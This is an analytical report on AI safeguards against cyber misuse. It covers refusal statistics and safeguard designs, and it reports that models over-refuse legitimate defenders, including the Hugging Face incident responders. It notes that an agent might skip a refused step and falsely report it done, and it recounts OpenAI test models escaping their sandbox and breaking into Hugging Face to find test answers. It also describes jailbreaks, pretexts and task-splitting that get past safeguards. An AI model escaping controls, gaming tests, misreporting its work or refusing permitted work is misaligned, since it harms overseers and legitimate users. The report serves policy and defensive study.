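A model that refuses half the time has a 97% chance of helping at least once in five attempts. If it refuses 90% of the time, the chance is 41% in five attempts and 88% in twenty. Compliance rates like Meta's, which average over individual answers, therefore understate how much help a user can get by asking repeatedly. Repetition fails only when the model refuses almost every time, as it may when the malicious purpose is explicit. AISI does not say how often V4-Pro refused, so these chances cannot be calculated for that model.

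Repeating a request to V4-Pro is also cheap. On tasks that V4-Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. If the user runs a private copy, no provider can notice the failed attempts.

SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, reportedly found an even sharper contrast between open-weight and closed models. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark with it. This account comes from The Next Web, which relies on a TechCrunch article and does not name the benchmark, say how many tasks Opus 4.7 declined, or specify whether the model itself refused or a classifier blocked the requests.

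The result for GLM-5.2 is the better supported of the two because it agrees with CAISI's. Irregular's tests of a self-hosted copy also support it. Irregular gave GLM-5.2 both artificial exercises and open-ended research on real software, and the model inspected source code, wrote its own tools and tested the targets' access controls. Irregular does not report how often the model refused, but a model that refused often is unlikely to have done this work.

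The Opus 4.7 result suggests that a closed model's safeguards can block most of a benchmark even when the tasks are for testing, but it is harder to generalise from because other closed models may behave differently. GPT-5.5 still gained a foothold on about half of the ExploitBench bugs when Lee and Brumley tested it through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that work across many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The only closed models in CAISI's safeguard tests were from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the tests may make closed models as a group look more resistant than they are.

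The unfinished benchmark also makes capability harder to compare. If a model refuses 80 of 100 tasks and solves 15 of the other 20, it scores 15% when refusals count as failures and 75% when they are left out. The 75% figure may not reflect the model's maximum capability either, because the 20 tasks it accepted could be easier or less obviously offensive than the rest. CAISI avoids this problem in its capability tests by using versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, but outside groups usually cannot do this.

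### Hosted services, correct answers and modified copies

None of these tests shows how an open-weight model behaves on its developer's own service. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warns that results might differ on Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, especially in tests of safeguards. AISI did not use the developers' services for its open-weight tests either, and Irregular hosted GLM-5.2 itself. Any filters on Z.ai's hosted version would matter most to novices, who are the most likely to depend on it. Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own, according to CAISI, and published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

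Like Meta's compliance test, these tests do not measure whether the compliant answers were correct. CAISI's detail score only counts relevant keywords, and CAISI says a parallel biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. ExploitBench can check whether an exploit works, but in the safeguard test CAISI reported messages completed rather than flags earned.

GLM-5.2's other results show that a model can be willing to attempt a task without being able to complete it. It never refused an exploit-building task, yet it earned only about a fifth of the available flags in CAISI's capability test. In Irregular's tests, it often completed the early stages of a long attack but finished none of the multi-stage scenarios. A finer grading scale can narrow the gap between compliance scores and actual success. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* uses such a scale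 in its dashboard's hacking test, rating responses from a flat refusal up to a complete answer with working code, so a vague but willing answer scores lower than a full one.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse open-weight models because it tried only prompts and no abliterated copies. Abliteration could greatly increase compliance with the 30 openly malicious requests, most of which GLM-5.2 refused, but it could not increase compliance on the exploit-building tasks.

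## Why hacking requests are harder to refuse than biological ones

GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks. Z.ai could train its next model to refuse such tasks, but many of the people who request them are defenders. Hacking skills are dual use, meaning the same skill serves both harmful and legitimate ends. Although biology is also dual use, there are reasons to think developers can block its most dangerous uses with less disruption to everyone else, but the evidence is mixed.

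### Authorisation and what a model can see of it

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) explain in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that testers usually go beyond an automated scan, exploring the system by hand and exploiting a real weakness. A criminal would run the same scan and try the same exploit, but without the owner's permission. Similarly, an analyst who wants to remove a malicious program and a criminal who wants to improve it both need to know how it stays hidden.

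Anthropic makes the same point in its account of the classifiers around Claude Fable 5. It says that for work such as developing exploits or moving between machines on a network, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model normally has only the conversation and any files or tools that come with it. It cannot check a contract, and anyone can claim to have permission. Anthropic sorts requests into four classes, mostly by what the work would offer attackers and defenders.

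| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
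| Benign | Incident response; log analysis; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Even the prohibited class includes things that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade security software. Anthropic blocks them because it thinks attackers have much more to gain from them. It also deliberately blocks some harmless requests that look too much like dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

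Lawmakers have had similar trouble. Happe and colleagues recount that a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, covered "intrusion software". Researchers and software companies objected that the rules hindered routine work, such as sharing vulnerability details across borders. The United States declined to implement the amendment as written, and negotiators later narrowed it.

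*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused defenders more often when the defenders mentioned authorisation. The paper analysed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 21.8% when the student mentioned being authorised or taking part in a competition, and 11.6% otherwise.

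Requests that mentioned authorisation may have been refused more often only because students mentioned it mainly when a request was sensitive. To test this, Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to leave out the authorisation, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. That would be reasonable, because attackers do claim permission, but it would also make models more likely to refuse defenders who truthfully say they have it.

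The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as others. But a classifier given only whether a request contained such words or a claim of authorisation scored only 0.572 at predicting refusals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have been responding to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which legitimate security work often has.

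The three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) date from 2024, so these refusal rates are no guide to those of current models. Some of the more striking results also come from very few conversations. For example, the models refused half of the requests that combined an attack-related word with a claim of authorisation, but the other published rates imply only about ten such requests.

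### Why biology might be easier

Most biologists and doctors never need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the few who do tend to work in institutions with their own safety reviews. A developer can therefore refuse a fairly narrow set of topics and inconvenience few legitimate users. Hacking has no similarly narrow set of topics to refuse, because almost every organisation with a network needs someone to check it for weaknesses, and much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming and system administration. This argument is plausible given how the two fields work, but it is not based on a count of the users whom refusals would affect.

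Happe and colleagues point out that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits abuse, while using an off-the-shelf language model costs very little. Someone who gets a dangerous answer about biology still needs equipment, materials and practice. An AI agent can carry out much of a network attack itself, so fewer obstacles remain if it fails to refuse. Refusals may therefore matter more in hacking, even though they are harder to get right, unless a biological attack could do enough additional harm to outweigh this difference.

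A pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, offers some indirect evidence. The testers gave 27 models, 23 open-weight and 4 closed, single requests for help with 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. They worded each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no particular purpose, and with a benign purpose such as research. They used no jailbreaks and did not try again after a refusal.

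Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. This compares only the two extremes, so it does not show whether claiming to be a researcher raises compliance or admitting to a harmful purpose lowers it. The difference matters for hacking because an attacker can give no purpose at all. It may also explain the apparent conflict with the student competition, where requests that did not claim permission usually did not mention it.

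In the pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (avoiding detection), planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. This fits the argument about narrow topics. Instructions for making explosives are easy to recognise as dangerous, whereas a journalist protecting a source might need much the same advice on avoiding detection as a terrorist. Hacking requests are probably more like the second group, but the published results do not include a separate rate for hacking.

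Of all answers, 57% were full refusals. Another 15% began with a warning or refusal but then supplied the content anyway, so they would be counted as safe in a test based only on the opening words. The sample had nearly 2,500 answers, a little over 90 per model, or about one for each combination of misuse and stated purpose. That is enough to show large differences between framings but not to rank similar models. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, were the safest in this sample.

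In the pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what testers could find in public sources. A model needed only one such answer to be counted, and the results do not separate biology from the other subjects. Still, they suggest that many developers have not blocked even the most dangerous topics, which should be the easiest to recognise.

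CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 also count against a simple rule that safeguards are weaker in hacking. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the US models, and in more detail, both with and without a public jailbreak. Other Chinese models answered even more of them. Yet GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests. If biology were always easier to protect, a model that could refuse those requests should have done at least as well on biology as the US models.

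The comparison has two weaknesses. CAISI calls the biology questions "sensitive" but doesn't describe them as openly malicious, so GLM-5.2 may have had less reason to refuse them. The US models also ran with their developers' classifiers on, so some of the gap in biology may come from filters that American companies built for that subject. Such filters are practical for a narrow topic, but a developer still has to build them.

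These results suggest that the topic itself can show that a biology request is harmful, while the main clue in a hacking request is often its stated purpose.

### Pretexts and split tasks in real attacks

The operators behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 hid their purpose by posing as security testers and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked routine. The harm came from combining those tasks against organisations that had not agreed to a test, and the operators kept that context from the model.

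AgentLair (2026) reports that once the pretext had worked, the model wrote exploit code, collected login details, installed backdoors and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. AgentLair also cites the security company ExtraHop's estimate that the operators put in 10 to 20% of the effort of a conventional campaign. That range is exactly what remains after subtracting the 80 to 90% of the work attributed to the AI, so the estimate may not be independent.

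Security specialists disagreed about how much the case mattered. At a conference in March 2026, Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that some people dismissed the disclosure as "a meaningless distraction", while others, including him, saw it as an important insight into how attackers will work (*Machine patience defeats human defenders*, 2026).

A false purpose misleads a model judging intent, while splitting the work across messages can defeat a classifier that reads each message separately, even if the classifier ignores users' claims about themselves. Checks that follow an account over time are more likely to work because they can connect the pieces, and Anthropic did eventually detect the campaign. Attackers can make the pieces harder to connect by spreading the work over several sessions.

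Both methods also appear in ordinary cybercrime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports on chat logs that the security company Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' machines. The attackers used coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their most common methods were splitting tasks and claiming to own the system they were attacking, and in many cases the assistant required no further proof of ownership. Talos found no sophisticated evasion techniques and concluded that the guardrails "did not provide much protection".

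The logs probably overstate how often refusals fail. They come from attackers who were using these assistants, so anyone who gave up after a refusal is less likely to appear in them. They are still strong evidence that persistent criminals can often succeed with a simple lie. Campbell and colleagues' students told the truth and met more refusals. The two groups used different models and different kinds of tool, so both results can be right. If both are, an unverified claim of authorisation is a poor basis for either helping or refusing.

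### The refusals at Hugging Face

False refusals do the most harm when a defender has little time. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems and was active there and on outside machines for more than four days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 of the agent's actions. The company's responders wanted AI to help them work through the records.

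Hugging Face's responders first tried leading closed models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Using AI, they worked out which login details the intruder had touched, separated real damage from decoys, and finished in hours what would usually take days. GLM-5.2 also deciphered most of the code that the agent had encrypted.

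The disclosure does not name the models that failed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face later identified them as Claude Opus and Fable, and that their guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Anthropic lists incident response and the study of malware as benign uses, so these blocks were mistakes by its own standards. A wide safety margin makes such mistakes more likely, because a file full of live attack commands looks much the same whoever submits it.

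Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this burden on defenders a "safety penalty" and says the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response. How much harm the delay did is less clear, because Hugging Face's disclosure does not give its length or say that the intruder stayed longer or took more as a result. Running its own copy of a model also had another advantage for the company, since the stolen credentials in the records never left its systems. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch quickly, but a hospital or small business in the same position might have had to do the analysis by hand.

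Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published the disclosure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been measuring their maximum capability on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-building tasks, with refusals reduced and its usual classifiers switched off. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

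The incident shows that strict filters can get in a defender's way. But the attacker was a set of closed models whose developer had turned the safeguards down, not a criminal with an unrestricted open-weight model, as many readers of the first reports might have assumed. In its later technical report, OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own safeguards here, but the claim is believable because the attacks on real systems were long and their purpose was barely hidden.

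### How strict refusals should be

Critics of strict safeguards cited the Hugging Face case before OpenAI's role was known. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that defenders cannot have their tools refuse to examine malicious code, or their accounts flagged, in the middle of an attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes both and notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. Hugging Face was more moderate in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

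The main argument against strict refusals is that they hinder defenders more than attackers. Attackers can lie about their purpose or switch to an open-weight model, while defenders may have to follow company rules about which tools they use. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to grow as defenders hand more work to AI agents. A person who meets a refusal can reword the request or do the job by hand, but an agent might skip the step and report that it has finished, leaving a system exposed.

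Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives part of this argument a mathematical form. The model in the paper concerns whether to release a system's weights, but a refusal also withholds a capability, so similar reasoning applies. Suppose that a group without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is:

e^(−λ*t*)

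If a capability is worth *q* to a group, access to it adds an expected *q* × e^(−λ*t*) after *t* years, where λ is the yearly rate at which the group finds a substitute. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year. If the capability is equally useful to both, withholding it therefore holds back a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

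These rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, may find substitutes very slowly. If their λ is close to zero, access gives them nearly the full value of the capability, and there may be many such attackers. Commey therefore treats default safeguards as useful against casual misuse, even when a sophisticated attacker can remove them. Depending on the inputs, any of the four release policies in Commey's model, from tightly controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, can come out best.

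Strict refusals are easier to justify for the strongest closed models, because their substitutes are weaker. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse Hugging Face's records, so blocking that work on a closed model did little to protect the public. But GLM-5.2 earned only about half as many ExploitBench flags as GPT-5.5, so a closed model's refusal to build exploits can deny an attacker help that the open-weight model cannot fully replace.

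Developers also have to consider how governments will respond if safeguards look weak. Forlini reports that the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 after reports of a jailbreak of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. The government also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. Defenders who depend on a model lose much more when it becomes unavailable than when it wrongly refuses some of their requests.

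Both arguments favour setting strictness task by task. Anthropic's policy on finding vulnerabilities already works somewhat like this. Its classifiers aim to block searches only for flaws that other widely available models could not find. The same test would allow most forensic work and restrict advanced exploit building. It would need regular updating, since each new open-weight release changes what counts as widely available. Penetration testers would still need the restricted capabilities. A model cannot verify their authorisation from a conversation, so providers would have to verify it through vetted-access programmes.

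## How providers restrict closed models

A provider that gives vetted users more help has to limit the help everyone else gets, often from the same underlying model. Anthropic and OpenAI do this by applying several layers of safeguards to risky requests, one after another.

### The path of a risky request

A closed model may itself refuse when someone with an ordinary account asks it to build an exploit for a known browser flaw. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive actions, such as deploying malware or stealing login details. On hard test cases taken from real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4. The cases include legitimate requests, so some of the failures are presumably false refusals. Users can still get past trained refusals with a plausible cover story.

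Classifiers can block answers that the model itself does not refuse to give. OpenAI runs two in sequence, starting with a fast one that checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk. Most conversations never need the slower check, which presumably keeps costs down. But an attack that the fast classifier mislabels as ordinary programming also skips that check.

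On its Opus 5 models, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. This makes it harder to hide a harmful instruction in an attachment. But material the user never typed can also set off a safeguard, which is a problem for an analyst who uploads an attacker's scripts to study them.

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can block it or pass it to a weaker model. By default, Anthropic passes flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic says users can turn this off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can reword it and retry. Passing a request on is better for defenders than blocking it, because they still get an answer from a capable model. Attackers can also get help this way, but no more than Opus 4.8 will provide. They also learn from the notice which wording set off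 the classifier.

Providers review accounts for patterns over time, which can reveal an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI sends an account that reaches certain risk thresholds to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. However, review is slower than a classifier, and someone who spreads the work over several accounts may stay below the thresholds on each.

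A banned user can open another account. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads the nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests requiring a minimum deposit. A deposit would make replacement accounts more expensive without forcing users to prove who they are. It would probably deter a teenager or a small-time criminal more than a state team.

### One model under two names

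On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model at the same price, and the only difference is that Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. This allows an unusually direct comparison of maximum and as-served capability.

Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of offensive hacking tests with classifiers blocking flagged requests, which kept the model from making any progress. Its as-served capability on those tests was therefore zero, even though Anthropic describes the underlying model as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. But the testers did not try to evade the safeguards, so the result applies to a user who gives up when blocked. For real users, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of being blocked, and that model might have completed some of the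 tasks.

Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions spent on essays and spreadsheets, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards affect security work. If 3% of sessions involved security and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

The safeguards also seem to make the models less useful to other users. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on Anthropic's published results, the September 2026 model Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, released the same month, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. paddo adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. If that is right, handing a request over to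 the fallback model can replace a well-defended model with one that is easier to attack, although the attacker also gets a weaker model.

Gleave doubts that providers can block hacking requests with a wide safety margin, as they can in biology. Fable 5 switched Gleave to Opus for asking how sake ferments, a minor inconvenience given the benefit of strict biology filters. But the code for a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder deep inside a system, is similar to the code for an ordinary driver. AI companies also earn much of their money from coding, so blocking everything that resembles an attack would be expensive. Anthropic accepted a wide margin when it launched Fable 5, but said from the start that it wanted to narrow the margin.

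Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 55% fewer requests were blocked in early tests with Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards no weaker than the old ones. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at telling attacks from legitimate work. Merely making the same classifiers less sensitive would also have let more harmful requests through.

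Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are again the same model. Fable 5.2 has cyber and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Anthropic described its four classes of request, the wide safety margin and the hand-over to Opus 4.8 when discussing Fable 5, and warned that the classifiers might change, so these details may not apply to Fable 5.2.

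### OpenAI's vetted tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI offered three versions of GPT-5.5 with different levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the differences with a request for code that demonstrates a published flaw. The default version declines, or a classifier flags the chat. The version for verified defenders writes the code but will not run it against a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds a tool for attacking live targets and checks it on a local test service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

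In August OpenAI reorganised vetted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the system-level safeguards from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gives access to models OpenAI trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login check.

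| Version | Who can use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved users of Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users of Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own test and is the share of requests the model complied with, not the share that led to a working exploit.

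Removing the system-level safeguards raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point. The trained refusals alone stopped almost all of these requests, and the classifiers were a backup. CAISI's capability tests also left trained refusals in place, which could have lowered some of the scores.

How much this matters depends on the test. On ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access performed better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the usual limit of 300 turns, so it cannot have refused most of those tasks. GLM-5.2 similarly refused none of the exploit-building tasks in CAISI's tests, though it refused most openly malicious requests. OpenAI's published examples from its completion test are short, blunt requests, such as one for a tool that bypasses a password prompt and decrypts browser cookies. Closed and open-weight models may therefore share the same weakness in their trained refusals, but a closed model's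 public version also has classifiers to catch some of what the refusals miss.

OpenAI controls both Daybreak tiers through identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal declarations. Since September it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make an account harder to steal. This is sensible, because a criminal who took over a Daybreak Red account would get a model that refuses very little. Identity checks can establish that a user works for a security company, but not that the company has permission to attack a particular target.

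### Attacks on the safeguards

AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before OpenAI released the model. Its testers found a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its separate external testing campaigns, but this does not show whether they would have blocked the one AISI found.

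Six hours is not much for a criminal group with the right skills, but the effort needed varies greatly between models. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but it also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. A jailbreak therefore shows little about how well a model resists misuse unless the tester also reports how much effort it took to find.

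Fable 5 did better than GPT-5.5 in its pre-launch tests. An external bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial period but did not complete it. Another tester, unnamed by Anthropic, sent openly harmful single requests with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short task and could go back and retry when blocked. Fable 5 resisted it better than earlier public Claude models. At launch, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

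*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, provides an independent comparison. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components, then used software to recombine them and test several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

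FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $24 for hacking alone and $58 for all the subjects in the test. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000.

A skilled attacker might break those two models for less than $14,000, because FAR.AI's figures assume an attacker who uses its toolkit without much further effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The figures also measure the cost of finding a jailbreak and leave out the cost of using it in a real attack while the provider is watching.

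Even so, the gap between the models' safeguards is large enough to matter. Despite strong safeguards at two companies, an attacker who cannot get help from Fable 5 can try other companies' closed models, some of which are capable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.5 in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench runs without reminders. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, so the other companies could probably close much of the gap.

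### The June 2026 access order

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the model. The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon contacted administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

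An official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal letter arrived that evening and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

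The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's "recklessness" in handling the warning. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic could have declined to withdraw a popular model within 90 minutes while remaining willing to repair the flaw once it knew what it was.

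They also disagree about what the jailbreak did. Fox Business says it unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. The technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

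Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but its account is specific enough for others to check. Some outside experts also supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. The Stack reported that more than 60 American security experts and executives signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the order.

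The government still had reason for concern. Someone had got past a new safeguard within days, and officials could not be sure that the next technique would unlock only routine work. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. This view judges risk by the maximum capability behind the safeguards, whereas Anthropic judged it by what the jailbreak actually gave an attacker. A regulator who takes the official's view will treat any jailbreak of a very capable model as urgent, even if a weaker model could have provided the same help.

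Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

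### Grading a jailbreak

Developers and officials had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft distinguishes three broad kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something probably harmless that the safety margin would normally block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

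The draft also sets out a five-point Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores four things and adds up the results:

- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- breadth, meaning how many kinds of target or task it works on
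- ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

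Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious at the time. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. Similarly, a jailbreak of a closed model becomes less serious once an open-weight model can do what the jailbreak unlocks, even if the closed model's developer has done nothing to block it.

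Amazon's technique would probably have scored zero or close to it on this scale, assuming Anthropic's tests of the other models are right. The scale therefore supports the position Anthropic took in June, which is a reason to have independent reviewers do the scoring. Still, comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to estimate the harm it adds. Reviewers could also apply the scale to jailbreaks of other models, such as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic published it as an early draft, not an agreed standard.

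### Why one success is worth less than it seems

A jailbreak shows that an attacker got past the safeguards at least once, but a long attack requires getting past them repeatedly without losing the account. If each message independently had a 1% chance of triggering a ban, an attacker who needed 10 messages would have about a 90% chance of finishing, while one who needed 300, the limit on an ExploitBench task, would have about a 5% chance. Real risks are not independent, and an attacker can resume on another account, but long attacks still give the provider many more chances to notice.

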